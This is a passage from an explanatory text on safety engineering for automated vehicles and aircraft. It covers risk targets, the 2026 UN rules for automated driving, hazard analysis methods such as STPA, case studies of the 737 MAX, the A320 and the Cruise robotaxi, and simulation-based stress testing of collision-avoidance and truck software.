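Engineers can't directly apply the airliner limit to a driverless car. The limit covers equipment failures, which accounted for only a tenth of the accidents in the Concorde estimate. Software that replaces a driver also takes over the driver's decisions, and it can make a fatal one even when every part is working. The FAA also lets manufacturers count on the crew to notice and respond to a failure if the warning is clear and the task is reasonable, but a driverless car has nobody to perform that task.

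The usual alternative is to compare automated cars with human drivers. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles for 2024. At an assumed average speed of 30 mph, that is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle-hour, or one per 2.8 million hours.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it includes a note giving an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and trucks. At 30 mph, that would be one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the US rate. The target is not binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

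These hourly figures look comparable, but they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner limit, one failure condition | One kind of catastrophic system failure | 10⁻⁹ |
| Airliner limit, 100 conditions | All catastrophic system failures | 10⁻⁷ |
| SORA target | Deaths on the ground | 10⁻⁶ |
| US roads, 2024, at 30 mph | All road deaths, whatever the cause | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
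| EU indicative target | Deaths in automated operation | 10⁻⁷ |

The US road figure is 360 times the 10⁻⁹ limit for aircraft, but this ratio exaggerates how much more dangerous driving is than regulators allow flying to be, because the road figure counts deaths from every cause, while the limit covers a single kind of system failure that might kill everyone on board. Comparing the risk to one traveller is fairer. If all 100 airliner conditions were at the limit and each killed everyone on board, a passenger's risk from system failures would be 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the average car carries 1.5 people, road deaths come to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per person-hour, or less for the occupants alone, because some of the dead were pedestrians or cyclists. The road figure is then about twice the aircraft figure. This still compares a permitted rate for aircraft systems with an actual rate for everything that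 goes wrong on the road, so it is weak evidence of how safe airliners are in service.

A benchmark based on human drivers depends on which drivers it includes. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales consulted on three options for how safe an automated vehicle should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

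The choice of human baseline makes a large difference because the average includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of all miles and account for half of all deaths. The other drivers then have a death rate of 0.67 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.2 for everyone. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.96 would be 20% safer than average but over 40% more dangerous than those other drivers. The comparison also depends on the roads, because a robotaxi that stays on slow city streets should have a lower death rate than a national average that includes rural highways, even if it drives no better than a person would on the same streets.

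The positive risk balance standard compares total harm with and without automated vehicles. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving argued in 2017 that authorities should license automated systems only if they promised to reduce harm compared with human driving. Whether a vehicle meets this standard depends on what it replaces. If a driverless taxi is twice as safe as a private car but takes its passengers from buses that are five times as safe as a private car, it will increase deaths.

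Britain combines the two ideas. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should improve road safety overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles* (2026) therefore covers both driving behaviour and the overall improvement in road safety.

### The UN rules of June 2026

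On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Their central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that the system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The rules set no maximum number of deaths per hour. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, emphasises that a manufacturer must make a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

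According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety over the product's whole life. They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that these test environments are credible. After launch, they must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. A Japanese representative explained, in minutes that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, that the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

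The forum adopted identical requirements under two international agreements, so press reports gave different starting dates. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. A notice dated 30 July gave member countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027. An official also gave a January date in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

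Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China, none of which is a party to the older agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which includes the minutes, records that members added the regulation to the agreement's registry on the day of the vote, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. Each country has to bring it into national law, so it has no common date for taking effect on the road, and approval in one country does not carry over to another. UN News expected the rules to take effect in roughly one month, which fits neither agreement. The six-month objection period for the UN Regulation began about a month after the vote.

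Countries adopted the "competent and careful driver" standard before settling how to apply it. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they interpret it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The proposal distinguished approaches based on a reference driver from those based on behaviour.

Comparing a car with a reference driver and assessing its behaviour can give opposite verdicts on the same crash. Suppose a pedestrian steps off a crowded pavement 20 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 30 mph, and the car hits them. A simple reference driver takes 0.75 seconds to react, then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. That driver would need 22 metres to stop and would also have hit the pedestrian, so the car passes. An assessor who looks at behaviour might fault the car for driving at 30 mph beside a crowded pavement. At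 25 mph, the same reactions and brakes would have stopped it in under 17 metres. A more elaborate reference driver could slow down in anticipation, but someone would have to decide when a careful driver would do so.

Another approach uses crash statistics for human drivers, which again raises the problem of whom to include. Under a later draft of the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should select, process and interpret such data appropriately. The draft treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers may combine approaches and allow for national differences, and no approach is presumed to be better than another.

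This flexibility is reasonable while nobody knows which approach works best, but it leaves the decision to whichever authority examines the manufacturer's argument. One authority might approve a car that another would reject, and under the 1958 agreement the second authority's country would normally have to accept the approval. The drafters expect to revise the rules at least twice, with final proposals due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

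### What an average can hide

A target for total deaths can be met while some people become less safe, as in Koopman and Widen's example of doubled pedestrian deaths. Positive risk balance and the EU's indicative figure depend only on the total, so both have this weakness if regulators rely on them alone. The law commissions' consultation also raised the question of how fairly risk is distributed.

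Koopman and Widen's suggested limit on harm to a particular group would address this, but deaths within one group are rarer than deaths overall, so it would take longer to find out whether a fleet was meeting the limit. Judging the car's behaviour in particular situations may reveal the problem sooner. A car that brakes late for pedestrians would fall short of a careful driver at a crossing, however well it protected its passengers on the motorway. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer's choice of approach could determine whether anyone notices such a problem.

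Regulators also have to decide who counts as a road user. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the UN definition. The draft already listed animal behaviours that a vehicle should handle, in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The group agreed to return to the question in July, after the vote.

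## Finding weaknesses by analysing the design

Engineers must list the ways a design can fail before they can compare it with a numerical target. They have several methods for doing this, and they start on paper, often before any hardware exists. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent, is simple enough to illustrate each method.

### Functions, parts and combinations

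Functional hazard assessment begins with a list of what the system is supposed to do. For each function, analysts work out what would happen if the system stopped performing it, performed it wrongly, or performed it at the wrong moment, and rate the severity of each outcome. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, could fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake too weakly, or brake hard on an empty motorway. Analysts can do this before anyone has chosen the parts, and their ratings determine how strict the later work must be. The ratings depend on assumptions about people. Losing AEB only removes a backup if an attentive driver is at the wheel, but it could easily kill someone in a driverless car.

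In failure modes and effects analysis, analysts list each way a part can fail, what that failure would do to the vehicle, and how anyone would notice. A radar might go dead, report objects that aren't there, or keep repeating its last reading. A dead radar is easy to detect, but one that repeats its last reading may seem to be working while the car approaches a pedestrian. The method is thorough for single faults but poor for combinations, since a system with 1,000 failure modes has 499,500 possible pairs. Analysts can also overlook accidents in which every part works.

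In fault tree analysis, analysts pick one bad outcome and work backwards to its causes, joining them with AND and OR. A small tree for AEB might be:

no braking for a pedestrian = (camera fails AND radar fails) OR computer fails OR brake actuator fails

A minimal cut set is a group of events that is just enough to cause the outcome. This tree has three: the camera and radar together, the computer alone, and the actuator alone. Suppose each has a probability of one in a million per trip, so the total is about three in a million. An engineer then notices that the camera and radar share a fuse, which blows on one trip in 100,000. A blown fuse is a cut set by itself, and it raises the total to about 13 in a million.

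A fault tree includes only the events that the analysts thought of, and it is a poor way to find a mistaken requirement. Suppose designers set automatic emergency braking to ignore stationary objects when the car is travelling above 50 mph, because too many of them turned out to be road signs and bridges. The car could then hit a stopped lorry even though none of the events in the tree had occurred.

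### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to address accidents like that one. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) dates the method to 2004. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes it as similar to fault tree analysis but covering a broader set of scenarios, including those in which nothing fails but the parts interact unsafely.

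STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be software or a person, bases its actions on a process model, its picture of what is going on. Accidents often happen because that picture is wrong. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) describes how analysts define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and then look for scenarios that could lead to them.

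*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) applies the method to AEB. The main hazard is an unsafe distance to the most important object ahead, which could be a vehicle, pedestrian or kerb. The AEB controller can command full braking or either of two levels of partial braking, and it sends the car's speed controller a status signal showing which level is active.

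Analysts then take each command and consider how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways, and Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, shows how to word the result: name the controller, what it does or fails to do, the command, and the context. The context is essential because full braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Applied to the full-braking command, the four types give entries such as these:

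| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | AEB does not command full braking when the car is about to hit a pedestrian |
| Given when unsafe | AEB commands full braking when the road ahead is clear and another car is close behind |
| Too early or too late | AEB commands full braking when the car no longer has room to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | AEB releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian |

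Timing should have its own row because a late command can look like a success in a log that records only whether AEB braked. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 11 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it starts braking 8 metres from a pedestrian, it hits them at 16 mph.

Each unsafe control action becomes a constraint on the design. In the 2022 analysis, the constraint for the missing command is that AEB must brake when the object is approaching and AEB detects an imminent collision. If the software never detected the pedestrian, the car could hit them without violating this constraint. Designers therefore need a separate requirement for correct detection, and the analysis does treat detection as an action that can be wrong or late.

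In the last step, analysts look for reasons why the command might be missing or ineffective. The software might classify a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle and predict the wrong path. AEB might brake correctly, but if its status signal arrived late, the speed controller could still be acting to maintain 30 mph, even though each controller was following its own rules.

The results are only as good as the control structure the analysts draw. If they leave out the remote operator, they will not find the operator's mistakes. STPA also doesn't estimate how often failures occur, and a single finding, such as "the camera software misses a pedestrian", may cover thousands of different images.

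### ISO 21448 and harm without a malfunction

Car makers use two international standards to address different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers those from systems that work as built. ISO 21448 traces such hazards to an insufficiency, which may be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. The insufficiency is harmless until a triggering condition exposes it. For example, a camera may fail to handle very bright and very dark areas in the same image. A low sun over a wet road is a triggering condition, and it leads to harm if a pedestrian is crossing at that moment and nothing else stops the car.

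ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. For AEB, the groups might contain:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Braking for a pedestrian in daylight | Braking correctly for someone on stilts, which nobody has tried |
| Unsafe | Missing a pedestrian against a low sun | Missing a pedestrian for a reason nobody has thought of |

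Developers try to shrink both groups of unsafe scenarios, the known and the unknown. For a known scenario, they can add a radar or exclude low sun from the operational design domain, then test whether the change worked. They use varied road driving, expert review or automated searches of simulations to find unknown scenarios, which they can then deal with in the same way.

Nobody can count the scenarios in the unknown unsafe group. A team that finds five new ones every month has no direct way to tell whether 20 remain or 20,000. A falling discovery rate is encouraging, but it could also mean the team keeps driving the same roads.

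### The 737 MAX and the three-second pilot

A team can also find a hazard and misjudge it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, a false angle-of-attack reading caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

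MCAS operated when pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high. According to the Indonesian investigators' conclusions, which AirInsight reproduces, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and let it move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side and two flight control computers that took turns. Code7700, a pilot's website, explains that each computer used only the sensor on its own side, though it could access the other computer's information. In a fault tree for unwanted MCAS activation, one bad sensor is therefore a cut set by itself.

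Boeing considered unintended MCAS movement in its functional hazard assessment but rated the effect as major within the normal flight envelope, which did not require a more rigorous analysis of the failure. This low rating made the use of a single sensor look acceptable, because the aviation scale allows major failures about 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to them.

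That rating depended on how the pilots responded. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that they would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing also did not examine repeated false activations. The Indonesian report concluded that the assumptions about the crew were incorrect and did not fit the "major" rating. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and it recommended changes to how such assumptions are used in certification.

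The same aircraft had flown with the same fault the day before it crashed. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) describes how a sensor error of 21 degrees on that earlier flight set off the captain's stall warning, along with airspeed and altitude warnings. When the pilots raised the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed, so the crew did not understand what was happening. They landed, and help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit as a passenger seems to have been crucial. The two crews' different outcomes are difficult to reconcile with a single assumed response time.

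The investigators named the sensor arrangement as one of nine contributing factors, Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports. A longer list of component failures would not have corrected the rating, because Boeing had already listed this failure. STPA might have helped, because analysts would have had to draw the pilots as controllers and consider what the pilots would believe with several warnings sounding at once. Thomas includes human confusion and flawed assumptions among the causes that STPA can help to anticipate. This assessment benefits from hindsight, though, and analysts who were sure that pilots would respond within three seconds could have made the same assumption in an STPA.

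### The A320 and the flipped bit

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot remained engaged and corrected the descent after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

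AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue identified the cause as one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help move the control surfaces on the tail and wings. A notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, adds that the aircraft probably dropped during a switch between ELACs.

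Investigators suspect a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit changes. The eight-bit number 00000010 is 2. Flipping its last bit makes it 3, while flipping its first bit makes it 130. The chip may be undamaged, so an engineer who inspects it later may find nothing wrong.

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, reports that Airbus had used a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out every other explanation it considered. But no burst of solar protons was under way on the day of the flight, so SIDC thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more plausible cause.

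The affected configuration was the ELAC B computer with software standard L104. European and US regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify it before the next flight, returning to the older standard, L103+. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, reported that about 6,000 jets might need the change. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that roughly 550 of 2,007 US aircraft needed it, at three hours' work each. By 1 December, fewer than 100 jets were still grounded, according to SIDC. The regulators acted so quickly because the worst case was an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure, which is far more serious than a 100-foot drop.

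In its preliminary account, the NTSB describes the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor, and its investigation was still open in May 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor. It keeps the ban on L104 but allows approved later standards as well as L103+.

Engineers have known about flipped bits for decades. Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, worked on the landing gear software for the Airbus A380. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), he recalls that the developers kept three copies of critical data, one with every bit inverted, so the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He guesses that L104 added a function without enough such protection, and that the other channels did not cross-check it. If he is right, the update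 introduced the weakness, and the analysts needed to work out again which stored values could move the elevator.

They would also have needed a realistic rate of bit flips. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, instruments at airliner altitudes recorded nearly ten times the normal radiation. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak. An average rate would understate the risk during such a storm, when many aircraft are exposed at once.

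### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the second movement was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a state in which it should be least likely to cause further harm, but the car had not detected the woman underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) attributes the outcome to several limits in the software. The software did not recognise that the car in the next lane was about to hit someone, and after that collision it lost track of her. When it began to pull over, it did not account for having just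 run over what was probably a pedestrian. One camera had a partial view of her legs, but the software could not detect that the car was dragging her.

In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is the software commanding the car to pull over while a person is underneath it. An analyst could find it by asking when the pull-over command would be dangerous. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car wait for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise's remote assistance staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, so they might well have kept the car still if it had needed their permission to move. A safety driver in the car could also have prevented the movement. A rule against moving after any crash would be too broad, because a stopped car could strand its passengers in fast traffic or block an ambulance.

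Other developers can add this scenario to their analyses only if they hear about it. Cruise did not volunteer details of the dragging to regulators, and it suspended its road operations in the following weeks amid allegations that it had withheld information.

### Probabilities for software hazards

A hazard analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios, and engineers disagree about whether to assign probabilities to those involving software. Leveson, whose book *Engineering a Safer World* describes STPA in detail, argues that such numbers are misleading. Design errors have no agreed failure rate, so an analyst who needs a figure for a fault tree may have to invent one or leave the software out, which in effect treats its probability of failure as zero.

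A bad guess about software failures can make the estimated total far too low. Suppose the hardware in the AEB tree contributes three failures per million trips, and an analyst guesses that the software contributes one per billion. The software then seems negligible. If it actually contributes one per 10,000 trips, the estimated total is about 34 times too low, and the team has spent its time on the wrong parts.

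Defenders of probabilities reply that a team has to decide which hazards to fix first. Severity alone does little to rank a driverless car's hazards because so many of them can kill. Engineers who choose between them are already judging likelihood, and colleagues can challenge an estimate more easily if it is written down. Even when a failure is certain under particular conditions, as with the overturned lorry, engineers can try to estimate how often it will happen.

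The reply works best for hazards that engineers have already found. They can measure how often a car meets a pedestrian against a low sun, but they cannot measure how often a coding mistake that nobody knows about will occur. Leveson's warning is therefore strongest where a fault tree contains a single box marked "software error". The 737 MAX does not settle the dispute, because Boeing rated the severity of an MCAS failure too low, and a team that ranked hazards by severity alone would have ranked MCAS just as low.

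An estimate that is too rough for certification can still help engineers set priorities. Suppose they think that low sun will cause a crash somewhere between once per 10,000 hours and once per million hours, and that another hazard will cause one between once per 100 million hours and once per 10 billion. Neither range could support a claim of one failure per billion hours. But if both ranges are right, low sun will cause crashes at least 100 times as often as the other hazard, so the team should normally address it first.

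## Searching simulations for failures

Hazard analysis finds only the dangers that analysts think to look for. A simulator can run thousands of variations on a situation, including many that no analyst would have thought of, but if the system is reasonably safe, nearly all of them end without incident. Engineers therefore use search algorithms to steer the simulated conditions towards failure.

### Falsification and its score

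Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system fail. It usually relies on a score for how close each simulation run came to failure, which for two aircraft could be the smallest distance between them. An optimiser repeatedly alters the disturbances, reruns the simulation, and keeps the changes that lower the score.

The head-on encounter worked out earlier shows how much a score helps. The controller averages three readings of the intruder's height and fails if their errors average −60 feet or less, so the average error plus 60 can be the score. Random errors cause a failure about once in 3,800 runs. An optimiser that starts with perfect readings and makes one of them 10 feet lower at each step causes a failure after 18 steps. A record of only whether each run failed would show no progress during the first 17 steps.

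Real scores rarely fall so smoothly. A change that eventually leads to a collision may at first move the aircraft apart, so an optimiser that accepts only improvements will get stuck. Simulated annealing, one of the methods Lee and colleagues mention, avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse score.

A more serious problem is that a failure with a low score can still be implausible. Lee and colleagues point out that testers can find a failure in almost any driving simulation, because an oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment. Similarly, an optimiser in the head-on encounter might return the failure caused by the single wild reading, which would almost never occur.

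### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent controls the environment and tries to make the system under test fail. The state is everything in the simulation at one moment, including the vehicles' positions and the software's memory. The agent's action is the disturbance for the next time step, such as a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. The simulator then advances one step, and the system responds.

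In the version that Lee and colleagues use, the agent receives

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s;
- a fixed reward, which may be zero, if the run ends in failure;
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the miss distance.

Likelihoods multiply from step to step, so their logarithms add. The failed run with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely failure.

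In the head-on encounter, a reading with an error of e feet earns a reward of −e²/1,800, ignoring a constant that is the same for every reading. Three errors of −60 feet earn −6 in total, while one error of −180 feet earns −18. Perfect readings earn 0, but the aircraft then pass 160 feet apart, which adds a penalty of 160. The agent therefore does best with three moderate errors, which are the most likely failure. If an engineer had entered the miss distance in miles, however, the penalty would be only 0.03. The agent would then do best by adding no errors, and the engineer might conclude that the controller was safe.

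### Tree search and neural networks

Lee and colleagues received a prototype of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set. They worked around this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. A seed is a number that determines which random values the generator produces, so the same seeds in the same order reproduce a run exactly. The agent chose a seed at each step and could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

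They used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each choice of seed as a branch. At a point that it has already visited, the algorithm picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward from runs that used the seed there, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the seed, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours seeds that it has seldom tried. The algorithm also adds new seeds gradually. With the settings for ACAS X, a point with 100 visits could have about 25. When it reaches a point that is new to the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds, then updates the averages along the branch.

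Seeds are convenient, but they don't let the search make small adjustments to a promising run, because changing the seed redraws every disturbance and neighbouring seeds produce unrelated ones. Deep reinforcement learning allows small adjustments by using a neural network that takes the current state and outputs the average disturbance to apply. Training shifts that output towards disturbances that earned more reward.

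*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) compared tree search with a neural network on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The agent controlled the sensor noise and how the pedestrians walked. In all three scenarios, the neural network found a more likely collision than tree search did, partly because tree search left small, pointless sensor errors throughout the run.

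The paper also reports that the network needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as tree search, but this comparison is less convincing. The researchers multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100 to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. Without that multiplication, tree search took about 4.9 million steps to find a collision in the first scenario but only 18,500 in the second, while the network took 800,000 in each.

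### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues stress tested ACAS X during its development. Each simulated aircraft ran the real collision-avoidance program, but much of the rest of the simulator was simple. The sensors had no noise, and pilots obeyed a first advisory after exactly five seconds and any later one after three. The search controlled only how pilots flew when they were not carrying out an advisory. The likelihood of each manoeuvre came from an encounter model based on US radar data.

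The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, running 2,000 simulations of each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, running 1,000 simulations of each, and found near mid-air collisions in 25. In a separate test, random sampling found none when given the same computing time as the search. These proportions are not failure rates, because the aircraft started on courses likely to bring them together and the search then looked for maneuvers that would cause a near-collision.

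Several of the failures involved timing. In one, ACAS X advised the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then began climbing from below, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot again took time to respond, which left too little time to avoid the other aircraft.

In simulations with three aircraft, the search exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level and lets the others avoid it. In some runs, all three received conflicting messages, so none got out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design flaws and not just quirks of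 the simulator.

Other failures were less useful. In some, a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or dived toward another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. The simulator left out the traffic alert that real pilots would have received beforehand, so these cases are even less likely in reality than in the model.

### Comparing two systems

Engineers who replace one system with another particularly want to know about failures that the old system would have avoided, and differential testing searches for these. Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one using ACAS X and the other using TCAS, the older system. The agent gained reward when ACAS X failed and lost reward when TCAS failed. As before, it also gained more reward for likely disturbances.

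They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X, and those 28 came from only ten encounters. When the team swapped the two systems to look for failures of TCAS, they found 39, from 22 encounters.

In one of the 28, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS prevented the near collision because it alerted both crews earlier than ACAS X did. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary advisories but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one of the 39, TCAS issued advisories just as two aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. Because the pilots responded late each time, the aircraft crossed twice more and came too close.

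The counts of 39 and 28 depend on what was searched and how well the search worked, so they don't establish that TCAS is 39% more dangerous. Large random simulations are better evidence for that comparison. In three sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%.

### A truck and a car cutting in

Much of the earlier work on road vehicles used simple academic driving models, which crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the driving software of Torc Robotics, a driverless truck company. Torc supported the work and employs three of the nine authors.

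In the main scenario, a vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At every time step, the researchers add a Gaussian error to the vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. The standard deviation of the error is 1 + 0.02x along the road and 0.2 + 0.00625y across it, where x and y are the distances to the vehicle in each direction. If these are in metres, the typical error for a vehicle 50 metres ahead is 2 metres along the road.

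They compared ordinary random sampling with two search methods. One was adaptive stress testing with a neural network. The other was diffusion-based failure sampling, which uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. Here, each example is a full sequence of perception errors. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 500 sequences from the noise model and simulate a run with each.
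2. Score every run by the smallest distance between the truck and the nearest vehicle, and keep the 30% with the smallest distances.
3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences from those runs, draw new sequences from it, and repeat.

After 1,000 training runs for each search method, the researchers evaluated the results:

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
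|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2,000 | 0% | None found | None found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The same random testing made a standard academic driving model crash in 40.1% of runs, so the truck's software was a much harder target.

### Why 94.6% is not a crash rate

The 94.6% figure measures how well the agent had learned, over 1,000 runs, which perception errors cause a collision, not how often the truck would crash in real cut-ins. The result also depended on the agent's training settings. In preliminary trials, Warner and colleagues increased the learning rate, which controls how far the network changes with each update, from 0.0003 to 0.001. The share of runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3%, although the truck's software was the same.

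The 3.1% is not a crash rate either, because the diffusion model is designed to favour dangerous errors. Estimating a real probability is a separate task that would require weighting each run by how often its errors arise. Even then, the result would apply only to cut-ins under this noise model.

The likelihoods are more informative than the percentages. The average log-likelihoods differ by about 1,380, so if they are natural logarithms, a typical collision from diffusion-based sampling is about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as likely as one from adaptive stress testing. That number should not be taken literally, because small differences multiply over a long run and the totals, which stop at the moment of collision, also depend on how long each run lasted. But the diffusion-based collisions are clearly the more likely ones, and Warner and colleagues describe the likelihoods of the diffusion-based failures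 as similar to those of ordinary random runs.

This is a surprising result for a method designed to find the most likely failure. One probable reason is the penalty for ending without a collision. In the preliminary trials, a penalty of 1,000 produced collisions in 72% of runs, with an average log-likelihood of −2,124. Raising the penalty to 10,000 increased the collision rate to 96% but lowered the average log-likelihood to −5,360. A heavy penalty encourages the agent to cause a collision even if that requires very unlikely errors. In principle, further training should lead it back to more likely failures, but 1,000 runs may not be enough.

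The noise model comes from a performance requirement, not from measurements of a real sensor. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor that meets the requirement will have errors no larger than the model's, so the truck should be at least as safe as the simulation indicates. This is reasonable for the size of the errors but ignores how long they persist. As the head-on encounter showed, persistent errors can cause far more failures than independent errors of the same size. A misaligned camera could therefore meet the requirement at every moment and still be more dangerous than the simulation indicates.

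### Sorting the collisions

Engineers need to know what hundreds of simulated collisions have in common before they can make much use of them. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis on 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. This method describes each sequence of errors as a mixture of a few shared patterns. Errors across the road followed nearly the same pattern in every collision. Errors along the road varied more, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into three groups.

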